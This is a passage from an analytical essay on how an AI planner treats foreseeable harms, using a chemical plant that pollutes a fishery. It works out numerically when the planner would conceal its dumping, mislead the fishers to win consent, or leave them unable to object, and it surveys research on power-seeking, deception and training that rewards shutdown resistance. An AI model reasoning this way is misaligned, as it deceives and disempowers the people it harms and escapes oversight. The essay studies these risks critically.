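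## What a planner does about a harm it has taken into account

In the chemical plant example, the planner treats its waste because that makes a court order less likely. Other things would make a court order less likely too. Several steps lie between the dumping and the end of the plan, and the planner can intervene at any of them:

dump the waste → fish die → fishers find out → fishers object → court stops the work

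### Five ways to deal with a reaction

| Response | Step it acts on | What the fishers are left with |
|---|---|---|
| Do less harm | The fish die | Their catch |
| Repair or compensate | The fishers object | Something in return for the catch |
| Win consent | The fishers object | A loss on terms they accepted |
| Hide the harm | The fishers find out | A loss they can't explain |
| Leave people unable to react | The court stops the work | A loss they can't contest |

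Only the first three responses help the people affected. A planner that compares routes by their chance of success has no reason to favour those three, because it counts all five the same way, as lowering the chance of a court order.

Even the responses that help people may help only some of them. Suppose the planner could dump the waste and pay the fishers enough to bring the risk of a court order down to 0.05. This plan would succeed with probability 0.95 × 0.95, or about 0.90, which is higher than the 0.882 for treating the waste. The fish would still die. The planner would pay the fishers only enough to keep them out of court, and it would pay nothing to a village downstream that couldn't afford a lawyer.

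People who judge repairs tend to ask for more than this. In *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (2026), people compared how well AI agents mitigated harm on a computer. Their instructions mentioned preventing the same harm from recurring and avoiding new harms from the repairs, such as downtime or legal risk. One person preferred an agent because it had written an incident report on the affected emails. A planner that only has to avoid a court order until the opening date has no reason of its own to meet these standards. Writing an incident report might even lower its chance of success, because more people would learn what had happened.

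The value of consent depends on how the planner gets it. *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, an essay from May 2026, argues that nobody has found a principled line between advising people and manipulating them, since even a plain fact can change what a person wants. One proposal is to build AI systems with no stake in what people end up wanting. The essay rejects this proposal for systems that have to explain difficult ideas, on the grounds that a system probably couldn't do so without caring whether the listener understood. The planner at the plant has a stake because it needs the fishers' agreement by a fixed date. If an honest account of the pollution would persuade them 60% of the time and a misleading one 90%, a planner that maximises its chance of success would mislead them.

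### A route that hides the harm

Suppose the fishers refuse both payment and consent. The planner then finds route D, which dumps the waste as route A does but conceals the dumping. Concealing it takes some time, so the chance of being ready by the date falls from 0.95 to 0.93, but the chance that the fishers find out and get a court order in time falls from 0.40 to 0.04.

| Route | Ready in time | No injunction | Plant running by the date |
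|---|---|---|---|
| A: dump the waste openly | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| B: treat the waste | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.882 |
| D: dump the waste and conceal it | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.893 |

A planner that maximises its chance of success picks route D, which pollutes the river as much as route A does.

Now suppose the planner gives the living fishery a value of its own, v, on a scale where opening on time is worth 1. Route D still scores 0.893, while route B scores 0.882 + v, so the planner chooses route B if v is above about 0.011. It would therefore treat the waste even if it valued the fishery only about one-ninetieth as much as opening on time.

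Before route D was available, the fish had much more weight, because their deaths under route A lowered the plan's chance of success by 0.38, about 35 times the 0.011 that would now be enough to save them. But that weight was *derived* from what the fishers might do, so the planner could remove most of it by hiding the deaths, which would not have reduced a *direct* concern for the fish. Under route D, the same number of fish die, but their deaths lower the plan's chance of success by only 0.93 × 0.04, or about 0.037.

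A small direct concern is enough here only because the threat of a lawsuit has already made dumping less attractive. The threat rules out open dumping and makes concealment worth some effort, which leaves routes B and D almost equally attractive. If concealment took no time and never failed, route D would succeed with probability 0.95, and v would have to be above 0.068. If unreliable treatment equipment gave route B only a 0.55 chance of being ready in time, v would have to be above 0.35.

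The planner's estimates also contain errors, which can easily be larger than the 0.011 threshold. Suppose its estimate for each route has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.05. It would then pick route B only about 55% of the time with v at 0.02, nearly twice the threshold, and about 90% of the time with v at 0.10. Designers who wanted to rely on direct concern would therefore have to set it well above the threshold.

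*The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) reports an experiment that tested a direct penalty for harm on agents built on language models. The agents could grant favours that bypassed the intended way of working, and some of these favours were traps that could harm a team that wasn't present. Without a penalty, 43.9% of the trap favours did harm. Penalising harm to the absent team reduced this to 24.1%, but the agents also granted fewer favours (70.5% instead of 77.5%), so part of the improvement came from helping less.

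The same researchers also gave the agents feedback from an automatic check for downstream errors. One version listed every file the agents had edited in the last round, and another identified the exact code that had broken the tests. They report that such feedback can help agents keep granting favours but carry them out more safely. This works when the agent already has some reason to avoid breaking other people's work. Better information about what gets the planner at the plant into court could improve route D as easily as route B.

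Choosing the size of a penalty is itself a problem. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) builds on attainable utility preservation, which Turner and colleagues published in 2020. That method penalises actions that greatly change how well an agent could achieve various other goals, on the theory that such actions probably also affect what people care about. The new version adjusts the size of the penalty as the agent works instead of fixing it in advance, which yields a formal guarantee on how often violations occur. Anyone who used such a method at the plant would need a way to detect violations without relying on the planner to report them.

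### The cooks who share a kitchen

Wentworth and Lorell, who used the example of a baker protecting the eggs needed for a cake, hope an agent could be considerate without a separate penalty for each harm. In the second half of *Instrumental Goals Are A Different And Friendlier Kind Of Thing*, they imagine a cook whose only final goal is a restaurant's long-term success. When a customer orders a chocolate cake, baking it becomes an instrumental goal.

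This cook doesn't know what customers will order tomorrow, so it makes sense not to waste ingredients or break tools that another dish might need. There are also other cooks, so if our cook uses some of the eggs, he should put the rest back where the others will look for them, or tell the others where they are. Serving the restaurant therefore involves being predictable and keeping one's actions visible.

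Clean plates, counter space and money are useful for almost any dish, so a cook who cared only about one cake might grab them all at the start, as people worry an AI would. The same usefulness gives a cook who cares about the restaurant a reason to leave them for whoever needs them, and to wipe down a counter when there is time. Wentworth and Lorell stress that this takes no "special sauce", because it follows from treating the cake as one part of a larger job.

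They admit that the cook might be willing to harm a taxi driver in another city, who has nothing to do with the restaurant. But they suggest that plans all over the world may depend on much the same things, as dishes depend on clean plates. A system that avoided interfering with those things would then stay out of most people's way, whatever its final goal was. They go further and propose dropping the final goal altogether, so that the system would have only instrumental goals, with constraints against spoiling other plans. They hope such a system would be *corrigible*, which roughly means that it would let people correct it and would not work against their control.

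At the plant, this proposal would count against route D because many plans depend on clean water and because concealment conflicts with keeping one's actions visible. It would still not protect a rare mussel that nobody uses, since hardly any plan depends on it.

Max Harms, who works on corrigibility at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, objected in the comments that the other cooks are working towards the same end, and that the point about being predictable and visible applies only to them. Two agents who know they share a goal, he said, will naturally coordinate. He expected an agent with only instrumental goals to be fairly easy to build, and to turn the universe into batteries, computers and robots. He saw no reason for it to respect agents with other final goals, and asked why it would let anyone else spend the money in its pocket rather than learn to guard its resources.

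The authors replied that Harms was thinking about agents, while they were thinking about goals and the constraints on them. They imagine each goal as a problem to solve, with constraints that protect other goals, and they hope that many different final goals would lead to roughly the same constraints. If turning the universe into batteries would interfere with many other plans, the constraints would forbid it. If the system did build batteries on a large scale, it would make them available for those other plans. Harms answered that this was very different from what he had first understood, and that there might be some hope in identifying such constraints if they exist.

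The reply changes which question needs an answer, but it doesn't give the planner a reason to protect the fishers. An agent with one final goal has to protect what its own other plans need, but training for success doesn't make it protect what everyone's plans need. The planner at the plant has good reason to tell its builders where the pipes are. It hides the dumping from the fishers because they want something that it doesn't, and the kitchen example offers the least guidance in that case.

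Another commenter suggested thinking of the constraints as prices. A single AI system running many robots might set internal prices for iron ore, robot time and permission to pollute, so that each part of the system paid for what it took from the rest. According to a further comment, under certain assumptions, any efficient way of dividing up scarce resources corresponds to some set of prices, where "efficient" means that nobody can gain without somebody else losing. A division can be efficient in this sense no matter who owns the river at the start. If the planner owns it, the fishers have to buy clean water from the planner, and killing the fish may be efficient if they can't afford to.

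### Plans that gather resources

A much gloomier argument appears in *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, the blogger Raemon's partly fictionalised 2022 account of a conversation with Wentworth. In the dialogue, Wentworth imagines a list of all possible plans for curing cancer, ranked by how likely they are to work. He argues that most of the plans that might work involve acquiring resources, and that most of them do so in ways that are bad for people. Human values are complicated, so a plan is unlikely to respect them unless something has selected it for doing so.

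According to the dialogue, this would be a problem even for a system that wrote plans without carrying them out. Its users would have to recognise which plans were dangerous, and might have to read very many before they found a good one.

One commenter asked which tasks the argument covers. He replaced curing cancer with other tasks, including beating a chess grandmaster, proving the Riemann hypothesis, founding a billion-dollar company and taking over the galaxy. The argument has the same structure each time, yet it clearly fails for chess, and he was willing to concede that it works for the galaxy. He asked what puts curing cancer on the dangerous side. Another reader thought that safety depends mainly on how easy a task is and how isolated it is from the rest of the world. That reader expected that a safe system could probably prove the Riemann hypothesis, which is hard but isolated, but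 probably couldn't found a billion-dollar company.

Even a plan to win at chess can have effects outside the game if it can include ways to influence the opponent. A third reader imagined an AI adviser looking for the plan most likely to beat a grandmaster. The adviser might suggest asking him how his trip to Madrid went, to let him know that someone has found out about his affair and so pressure him into losing on purpose. Chess programs don't do this because they search only moves on the board. A planner that can predict how people react can consider more options, and it could use the same knowledge to avoid offending people or to pressure them.

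Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) give a mathematical version of the pessimistic argument in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*. They divide a universe into regions. An agent acts in each region, and some actions need resources while others produce them. The agent assigns a value to the final state of each region and picks the strategy with the highest total. If it is *indifferent* to a region, that region's state does not affect the total.

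Resources never hurt this agent, because it can leave them unused. Suppose it can extract resources from a region without lasting loss, and these would let it do better elsewhere than it ever could without them. If the agent is indifferent to the region, every best strategy takes resources from it. A further theorem covers an agent that cares about the region. Every best strategy still takes resources there if the gain elsewhere is greater than the difference between the region's best and worst states, by the agent's own valuation. The same comparison applies at the plant, where concealed dumping gains about 0.011, so a concern for the fishery worth 0.005 wouldn't protect it.

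A toy example in the paper suggests that a larger concern can also go wrong. Each region is a row of bits, and the agent wants as many ones as possible. It can burn a bit to gain energy, which ruins the bit permanently, or spend energy to turn a zero into a one. In a region it doesn't value, it burns essentially everything, provided that it has enough zeros to change elsewhere. In a region it values, it still burns zeros or turns them into ones until at most one zero is left. In both cases, anyone who lived there and liked the original pattern has lost it. Similarly, a planner that valued "a river full of fish" might treat its waste and then stock the river with whichever species breeds fastest.

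Benson-Tilsen and Soares also use the model to answer an optimistic argument similar to the one from reactions. Waser had claimed in 2008 that intelligent systems must become ethical, because cooperation and trade help with almost any goal. They reply that an agent will trade only while it gains more by trading than by taking. Trading may gain it more as long as people can make taking difficult enough, but not once a machine is much more powerful than all of humanity combined.

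The paper acknowledges its model's limits. The agent works out the best possible strategy, which makes it nearly omniscient, so the theorems can't predict when a real system would start behaving this way. The model also doesn't properly account for other agents who compete for the same resources. It could include people who fight back only as a predictable part of a region, and having to fight them could make taking resources not worthwhile.

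A more recent paper, Tarsney's *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), supports a weaker conclusion. Tarsney defines power as the range of probabilities an agent can bring about. An agent whose goals we know nothing about is more likely than not to choose an option that offers everything another does and more. He also proves that no complete ranking of options by power can predict such agents' choices. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. One option lets the agent rule out any one outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely. The other lets it raise the chance of any one outcome to 1 in 4, leaving the rest equally likely. An agent that only wants to avoid one outcome prefers the first option, while an agent that only wants to bring about one outcome prefers the second, and neither option is simply more powerful.

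Tarsney concludes that the pull of power best predicts the behaviour of agents with a good chance of near-absolute power. It may predict little about what an agent will do in a world with many powerful actors, where seeking power is risky and means giving up other things. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* reaches the more sceptical conclusion that none of the leading defences establishes a claim strong enough to support the argument for catastrophe.

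An agent can gain power without taking it from anyone. In Tarsney's example, friends ordering pizza are all so deferential that any one of them could choose the toppings, so each has absolute power over the pizza. But when people want different things and won't defer, one person can be sure of an outcome only if the others can't prevent it. The fishers won't defer to the planner, and their right to go to court gives them power to stop the plant, so the planner could increase its own power over the outcome by reducing theirs.

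Turner objects to the idea that danger lies in the plans themselves, whatever system is choosing among them. He argues that anyone who claims most successful plans are dangerous has to say how a system comes up with plans and picks from them. A system that is averse to lying will settle on a different plan from one that isn't, even if both face the same world and want the same result. The world determines how much choosing a safe plan reduces success, but whether a system accepts that reduction depends on how it chooses. At the plant, treating the waste instead of hiding it reduces success by 0.011. Turner does allow a weaker claim, that training a system hard for success might by default give it a way of choosing that favours dangerous plans.

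### Careful, secretive or controlling

A recklessly misaligned system that dumps its waste openly will often fail, so the pressure to succeed gives it a reason to change. Whether it becomes more careful depends partly on how well the alternatives work. Concealing the waste (route D) is better for the planner than treating it (route B) only while the risk of an injunction under route D is below about 5%, so inspections that raised this risk from 4% to 6% would be enough to make it treat its waste. If the planner could use the better treatment equipment of route C, which succeeds with probability 0.921, even a 1% risk of an injunction would make concealment the worse choice.

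These figures would change if the planner gained influence over the inspectors or the courts. A planner too weak to affect them has to take their reactions as given, but a more powerful one can plan to influence those reactions. People's ability to respond therefore protects them less against more powerful systems.

What a planner does about a harm also depends on how developers measure success. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) warns that training on measurable success can reward any strategy that removes obstacles, including deception and resistance to being switched off. An agent that nobody checks will then pursue what people measure at the expense of what they intended. If developers measure success only by whether plants open on time, route D earns more reward than route B, and training will favour it.

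Designers can also give a system reasons to avoid concealment that don't depend on the odds of being caught. Potham and Harms (2025) propose models whose overriding goal is to keep particular people able to guide, correct and control them. Hiding the dumping from those people would defeat that goal even if they never found out. The model would still need a reason to be open with everyone else. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* puts most weight on a motive to reject certain *actions*, such as going rogue, and less on an AI system sharing people's long-term aims. A planner that refused to deceive people would reject route D even if it didn't care about the fish, and it would still refuse if concealment became easier. But a rule against deception can't replace concern for the harm, because the planner might go back to dumping openly if the fishers moved away.

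When a planner controls what people know or whether they can object, it has gone beyond recklessness, because gaining that control is part of its plan. The two threat models can therefore describe the same system at different stages, with the same goal and the same indifference to harming fish. Developers might not notice the change. Out of 100 plants, open dumping would lead to about 40 injunctions, concealed dumping to 4 and treatment to 2. If the number fell from 40 to 3, developers would have little idea whether their system had started treating the waste or concealing the dumping. They would need injunction records from more than a thousand plants of each kind to tell a 2% rate from a 4% rate, whereas testing the river water could show the difference at the first plant.

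## Whether a harm that is taken into account is still a side effect

A planner that dumps its waste and conceals the dumping (route D) has predicted that the fish will die, that the fishers will sue, and that hiding the evidence will be worth the delay. It may seem odd to call the deaths of the fish a side effect when the planner has designed its whole route around them.

If taking a harm into account made it a means, the argument from reactions would show that a planner under pressure to succeed *intends* the harms it causes, though the argument was only about whether it takes them into account. The difference between intending a harm and merely foreseeing it matters outside the theory of planning too, because moral philosophers and criminal lawyers often judge intended harms more severely.

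### Three marks of an intended effect

According to Bratman, who described the two bomber pilots, someone who intends an effect looks for ways to bring it about, tries another way if the first fails, and rules out options that would prevent it.

In *Contrastive Intentions*, Peet (2023) applies these marks to a man called Ben. A billionaire offers Ben $3,000,000 to pump poisonous gas into a house, and will pay him only if the house fills up. Ben starts pumping, discovers that there is a family inside, and reluctantly carries on. He never has to work out how to kill them, and he isn't trying to. He would let them live if he could still fill the house, and doing so wouldn't defeat any of his aims. The deaths have none of the three marks, even though he knows the family will die and chooses to go on.

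The fish on route D are in the same position as the family. The planner doesn't look for ways to kill them. If the waste were too weak to kill them, it wouldn't look for a stronger poison. If someone offered it a filter that saved the fish and took no time to fit, it would have no reason to refuse. But concealment has all three marks. The planner looks for ways to hide the dumping, moves the pipe if someone spots it, and rejects any option that would draw attention to the river, such as publishing water tests.

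When the planner treats its waste instead (route B), the *survival* of the fish has the marks of a means. The planner looks for a treatment that keeps them alive, tries another if the first fails, and turns down a cheaper cleaning chemical that would kill them. It does this only as long as keeping the fish alive is a good way to avoid a lawsuit.

*Intention, Foresight and Responsibility*, a chapter on intention in criminal law, offers a simpler check. If an intended effect doesn't occur, the action has at least partly failed, whereas whether a side effect occurs is irrelevant. The fish don't quite fit this description. If they survived the dumping on route D, the planner's chance of success would rise from 0.893 to 0.93 × 0.98, or about 0.911. Their survival would help the planner, so it is relevant, but it wouldn't be a failure.

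A plan-relevant effect may help or hinder the plan, but only one that helps can be a means. The harms in the argument from reactions are plan-relevant because they hinder the plan, and an agent can plan around such obstacles without wanting them to exist.

Everyday language blurs the distinction between intending a harm and foreseeing it. According to Peet, experiments by Joshua Knobe found that people readily say someone brought about a foreseen harm "intentionally", yet most avoid saying the person *intended* it. Someone who says the planner polluted the river intentionally may therefore mean only that it knew it was causing pollution.

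### Deciding on a harm without intending it

There is still a reason to think that the planner intends the deaths. It accepted route D as a whole, with the dead fish in full view, and agents normally intend what they have decided to do. Rozeboom (2015), in *Side Effects and the Structure of Deliberation*, turns this worry into a puzzle made of three plausible claims:

1. A fully rational agent can foresee an important side effect of its action without intending it.
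2. If a fully rational agent considers an important side effect while deliberating and then decides to act, it decides to bring about that side effect too.
3. An agent intends whatever it decides to do.

They can't all be true, because if deciding on route D means deciding to kill the fish, and the planner intends whatever it decides, then it intends to kill the fish.

Gilbert Harman argued in 1986 that decisions do not include side effects. An agent can keep track of side effects among its beliefs, so putting them into its decisions as well would waste effort. A decision needs to contain only an end and the means to it. A planning program like BURIDAN, which treats a predicted lawsuit as a threat to the steps of its plan, already works in much the same way. On Harman's view, the planner has decided to dump and conceal, and merely believes that the fish will die.

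Stewart Goetz reached a similar conclusion in 1995 with a different argument. He held that a decision includes only the features of an action that the agent counts in its favour. The fish's deaths count against dumping the waste, so the planner's decision doesn't include them. The decision could include a side effect that the planner welcomed, for example if the waste also killed the weeds that kept blocking its water intake.

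Rozeboom thinks that both views misunderstand what a decision is for. He imagines a father who can't both collect his child from school and get to a job interview. The father decides to go to the interview but treats leaving his child at school as something he predicts rather than decides, because the choice makes him uncomfortable. He hasn't settled what to do, since he still isn't willing to accept leaving the child there. Rozeboom argues that believing a bad effect will follow isn't enough, because learning of a serious one after a decision can reopen the question, which couldn't happen if belief alone settled it.

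This argument is weaker for a machine. The father is torn and has to overcome his reluctance when he decides. A planner that compares 0.893 with 0.882 has no reluctance to overcome, so it isn't clear that it has to do anything more than predict that the fish will die.

Bratman accepted that decisions include side effects but denied that we intend everything we decide. He thought that an agent should choose between whole scenarios, because if she notes each bad effect and then sets it aside, she may never consider how bad the effects are together. She can still intend only part of the scenario she chooses, because her standing policies, such as never aiming at the death of an innocent person, rule out intending the other parts.

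This has an awkward result for planners. A planner that had a policy against killing fish, but went ahead with a plan that killed them, would not intend the deaths. If it had never had the policy, nothing would filter the deaths out of its intentions, so it might as well intend the whole scenario. Rozeboom objects more generally that agents can leave side effects out of their intentions whether or not they have the right policies. Peet adds that policies allow exceptions, so an agent might intend a harm as an exception to its rule. Someone with a policy of wearing a seat belt, for example, can leave it off in special circumstances and still keep the policy.

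Rozeboom's own answer starts from the claim that a person has to give an action a purpose before she can deliberate about it. In his example, a woman is considering whether to ask her supervisor for the Fourth of July off so that she can watch her son march in a parade. While she deliberates, she has a *qualified intention* to ask for the day off in order to see the parade, provided that she decides to. She may notice that her request would distract the supervisor from her colleagues' poor work, and may even be glad of it, but the distraction isn't the purpose she gave the request. Once she decides to ask, the proviso is met, and she simply intends to ask in order to see the parade. Her intention therefore doesn't include the side effects she considered, even though her decision does.

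This suits a planner well. Its search proposes each route as a way to get the plant running, before it has worked out what else the route would do. It considers the predicted fish deaths later, when it evaluates the route. Rozeboom's account implies that if the planner intended the deaths, it would also have to watch for any further steps needed to make sure the fish died, which would be wasted effort. Peet isn't persuaded, because he thinks intentions are the conclusions of practical reasoning, a view Rozeboom has to deny.

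Peet would keep all three claims and redefine intention. In his view, we intend one thing *rather than* another. Ben intends to kill the family rather than stop pumping, but he doesn't intend to kill them rather than let them live. Similarly, the planner intends a dead river rather than a lower chance of opening on time, but it doesn't intend a dead river rather than a living one with the same chance.

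A planner that knowingly goes ahead has still done more than foresee the harm. In *The Double Failure of ‘Double Effect’*, Roughley uses Harman's phrase "total package" for what an agent opts for, and says that the agent aims at one part of the package and *accepts* the rest. If Gill drinks several gins to get drunk, knowing that she risks a terrible hangover, she accepts the risk. The planner, too, is better described as accepting the deaths of the fish than as foreseeing them. Roughley also argues that the difference between aiming at a harm and accepting it does not support the doctrine of double effect, so the planner would not be excused on the ground that it only accepted the deaths.

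### Acting because of an effect

Some plans depend on effects that their makers are not trying to produce. The philosopher Frances Kamm's example is the Party Case, which Liao describes and criticises in *The Loop Case and Kamm's Doctrine of Triple Effect*. We want to give a party to have fun. It will leave a big mess, and we wouldn't give it if we had to clean up alone, but we expect our friends to feel indebted to us and help. Kamm says that we give the party *because* our friends will feel indebted, but not *in order to* make them feel indebted. Fun is our primary reason, and their help is a secondary reason because it removes an objection to having fun.

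The case is a problem for a common test of intention, which Liao calls the Counterfactual Test. By this test, we intend an effect if we would decline to act because the act wouldn't have that effect. We wouldn't give the party if our friends weren't going to feel indebted, so the test implies that we intend them to feel indebted. Kamm concludes that the test is wrong.

Kamm used the distinction to explain a harder case. A runaway trolley is about to kill five people, and we can switch it to a side track that loops back towards them. One man is on the loop, and the trolley will stop only because it hits him. Many people think we may switch the trolley, even though hitting the man seems to be the means of saving the five. In Kamm's view, we switch it to stop it from hitting the five from the front, and we do so because it will hit the man, but not in order to hit him.

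Liao doubts that anyone has such a narrow goal. Being hit from behind is as deadly as being hit from the front, so the goal must be to keep the trolley from hitting the five at all. Pruss (2022), in *Triple effect, looping trolley and felix culpa*, adds that the five are never in danger from behind, because the man is there from the start. His body therefore doesn't remove a second problem, unlike the guests, who clean up a mess.

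Kamm also relied on Bratman's marks of intention, and Liao argues that two of them exclude obvious cases. Suppose your mortal enemy asks you to pass a tray of nuts, and you pass it after noticing that it contains a kind he is fatally allergic to. You haven't looked for ways to kill him, and you won't try anything else if he decides not to eat the nuts, yet you clearly intend his death.

A planner could come across a useful harm in the same way, so the absence of these two marks can't prove that it doesn't intend a harm. You pass the tray hoping that your enemy will die, but the planner gains nothing from the deaths of the fish on route D and has to hide them.

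Liao's other main objection is that acting because of an effect may be no better morally than acting in order to produce it. Even the party's hosts seem to take advantage of their friends' good manners, and it would be more respectful to ask for help. In his Dinner Case, we invite a very wealthy friend to an expensive restaurant. We want to enjoy his company, but we wouldn't go if we expected to pay, and we know that he will insist on paying. We seem to be manipulating him, even though we don't arrange the dinner to get his money. Liao then supposes that we resolve to take the bill and refuse his first offer to pay. We now run a real risk of having to pay, but we may still be treating him as a "walking check book".

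Kamm defended the party on the grounds that the guests only remove a mess they make themselves, so the hosts end up no better off than if the guests had never come. Liao replies that friends aim to do more than break even. *Intentions, motives and the doctrine of double effect* (2010) defends a distinction like Kamm's between an effect the agent intends and one that motivates the action. It holds that the distinction matters morally because whether an act is permissible depends partly on how it forms the agent's character. That reason would apply to a planner only if the planner had a character that its actions could form.

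### A plan that relies on its victims

Route D isn't much like the party. The planner hides the dumping to keep the fishers from finding out, so their ignorance is one of its aims.

A closer match is a plan that leaves its victims to solve a problem it creates. Suppose the fishers can't afford a lawyer, so nobody will sue, and treating the waste succeeds with probability 0.90. Dumping is faster, but dead fish will drift into the plant's cooling intake. If nobody removes them, there is a 0.50 chance that they block the intake and stop the plant from opening. Dumping then succeeds with probability 0.95 × 0.50, or about 0.48. But the fishers need the channel clear for their boats, so they will almost certainly haul the dead fish out. That cuts the risk of a blockage to 0.02 and raises the chance of success to 0.95 × 0.98, or about 0.93.

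The planner dumps the waste because the fishers will clean it up, but not in order to make them clean it up, just as the hosts don't give a party to have their floors swept. The fishers lose their catch and several days of work. The planner *relies on* their response, since the plan would be a poor one if they refused.

Liao's complaint is much stronger here than at the party, because the guests enjoy themselves, while the fishers get nothing and never agreed to any of it. Pruss argues that good effects that come about through a foreseen harm can help to justify an action, but only if the good the agent is aiming at isn't trivial compared with the harm. In his example, moving a fallen tree to save Alice's leg will make a hungry bear notice Carl and eat him instead of Bob. Pruss thinks that you may move the tree to save her leg, since the bear would have eaten someone anyway, but not to pick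 up a penny. This limit would also count against the planner, which destroys a fishery to raise its chance of opening on time by about three percentage points.

### A test based on alternatives

These cases depend on judging what a person is trying to achieve, which is hard to do for a machine. *The Reasons that Agents Act*, by Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, instead defines intention by comparing actions. An agent intends an outcome of its action if guaranteeing that outcome under another action would make the other action just as good. In one example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car as well. He intends to get the money, because he would no longer want to start the fire if the money were coming anyway. He doesn't intend to destroy the car, since knowing it would be destroyed anyway would not stop him from wanting to start the fire.

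Written out for a planner that picks route r when it could have picked route s, the planner intends an outcome Y if

E[U | r] ≤ E[U | s, with Y as it would have been under r].

For the chemical plant, E[U] is a route's chance of success. If no single outcome satisfies the condition, several can satisfy it together, as long as each one is needed.

The table applies this to the plant. The last row assumes that if the fish died while the planner was treating its waste, the fishers would be as likely to win in court as if it had dumped the waste openly.

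| Choice | Chance of the chosen route | Outcome guaranteed under the other route | Chance of the other route then | Intended? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B (treat) over A (dump openly) | 0.882 | The fish survive | 0.95 × 0.98 = 0.931 | Yes |
| D (dump and conceal) over A | 0.893 | The fish die | 0.57 | No |
| D over A | 0.893 | The fishers don't find out | 0.95 × 0.96 = 0.912 | Yes |
| D over B | 0.893 | The plant is ready as early as under D | 0.93 × 0.98 = 0.911 | Yes |
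| D over B | 0.893 | The fish die | 0.90 × 0.60 = 0.54 | No |

A planner that chooses treatment over open dumping intends the fish to survive. One that chooses concealment over open dumping intends to go undetected. It doesn't intend the fish to die, because they also die under open dumping, which it still ranks lower. Compared with treatment, concealment lets the planner finish earlier, so it intends the earlier finish, and the deaths are again a side effect.

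The full definition is narrower still, because it also specifies the circumstances in which the agent intends an outcome. Under open dumping, there is a 0.60 chance that no court order comes even though the fish die. In those circumstances, the planner gains nothing if the fish survive, so their survival doesn't count as intended. The planner intends to save the fish only when their deaths would have brought a court order.

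The definition also supports Kamm's view of the party when the alternative is staying in. If the fun were guaranteed either way, staying in would be just as good, so the hosts intend the fun. If only the guests' feeling of indebtedness were guaranteed, staying in would still be no fun, and there would be no mess to clean up, so the hosts don't intend the indebtedness. The result changes when the alternative is a party with equally amusing strangers who would leave without helping. That party would be just as good if the strangers were sure to feel indebted and help too, so in choosing friends over strangers, the hosts do intend the indebtedness.

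In *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018) made this dependence on alternatives explicit. They imagine someone who takes a job that pays $1,000 and impresses his girlfriend. If the alternative is having no job, he intends both to earn the money and to impress her, but if it is another job that pays the same and would please his parents, he intends only to impress her. Whoever applies their definition decides which alternatives count. Peet's idea that we intend one thing rather than another would explain why the answer should vary with the alternatives.

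Ward and colleagues built on this work and corrected part of it. By Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's 2018 definition, an agent intends to bring about the *best* values it thinks possible for the variables it intends to affect. Suppose a recommender system's goal is to keep people watching, and it would do best if a user fell asleep with the app running. It can't make anyone fall asleep, but it can show addictive videos. By the 2018 definition, it intends the viewing time it gets from sleeping users, which it can't influence, but not the viewing time its addictive videos produce. Ward and colleagues' definition reverses both results. They also prove that, by their definition, an agent can intend an outcome only if its decision causes that outcome in its own model of the world.

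In the plant example, the fishers might move away for their own reasons, which would suit the planner even better than if they stayed and didn't sue. The older definition would imply that a planner that treats its waste intends the fishers to move away and doesn't intend to keep them from suing.

A harm can pass the test. Suppose the fishers oppose the plant whatever it does with its waste, because its jetty blocks their boats, and they have a 0.30 chance of stopping it. If the fish died, most of the fishers would leave, and that chance would fall to 0.05. Dumping succeeds with probability 0.95 × 0.95, or about 0.90, and treatment with probability 0.90 × 0.70 = 0.63. If the fish were guaranteed to die under treatment too, its probability of success would rise to 0.90 × 0.95, or about 0.86, which is still less than dumping's. Guaranteeing the faster construction as well would make the two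 routes equal, but guaranteeing only the faster construction would not. The planner therefore intends both outcomes, and it is killing the fish as a means.

Whether a harm counts as intended can depend on how finely the planner's model divides the world. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner point out that on the looping track, someone who treats hitting the man and killing him as separate events intends only to hit him, while someone who can't imagine one without the other intends his death. Similarly, if the smell of the waste drove the fishers out and the deaths of the fish played no part, a planner that represented the smell and the deaths separately would intend only the smell, but a planner whose model had a single entry for "ruined river" would intend the deaths too.

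The definition also suggests a way to test what a system intends without examining its inner workings. The experimenter guarantees an outcome and sees whether the system changes what it does. In one video game, researchers trained an agent on levels where a coin always lay at the right-hand end. When they put the coin directly in front of the agent, it still ran to the end of the level, so getting the coin can't have been its whole reason for going there. At the plant, developers could arrange for the fishers never to learn of any dumping and tell the planner so. If the planner then stopped hiding its pipes, it had been hiding them to avoid detection.

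Such experiments can mislead. GPT-4, a 2023 OpenAI language model, translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Applied naively, the test implies that GPT-4 intended to teach the user to make the explosive. Ward and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may not have connected the text with an explosive until the user named it, or that the extra sentence may have made it give more weight to avoiding harm. They also note that the definition suits systems that adapt almost perfectly to changes in their surroundings, and that it is unclear how far language models do so.

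### Considered, relied on and intended

A planner can consider a harm, rely on it or intend it. It considers a harm if it represents the harm and the harm influences which route it chooses. It relies on a harm, such as the fishers' days of unpaid work, if the route would be a poor one without that harm. It intends a harm if it would lose a reason to choose the route if the same harm came about some other way.

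The argument from reactions shows only that the planner considers harms. It concerns harms that cause trouble for the plan, which the planner has reason to prefer didn't occur. For the planner to rely on a harm or intend it, the harm or the response to it must help the plan, and the argument doesn't imply that it does.

The differences affect what it would take to stop the planner. Suppose someone offers it the better treatment equipment of route C, which has a 0.94 chance of being ready in time. The planner that conceals its dumping accepts, because treatment now succeeds with probability 0.921 and concealment with only 0.893. The planner that relies on the fishers to clear its intake also accepts, but the margin is narrower, 0.94 to 0.93. The fishers could also have stopped that planner by leaving the dead fish where they were. The planner that dumps waste to drive the fishers away refuses,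 because even with the new equipment, treating the waste would give it only a 0.94 × 0.70 chance of success, or about 0.66, against 0.90 for dumping. If the first load of waste didn't kill enough fish, it would have a reason to dump more.

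## What AI agents of 2025 and 2026 do about side effects

The planner at the chemical plant spares the fish only while the fishers can stop it. An experimenter would test whether a real AI agent behaves this way by keeping the harm the same and changing only whether the people harmed can affect the task.

### The same harm with and without a reaction

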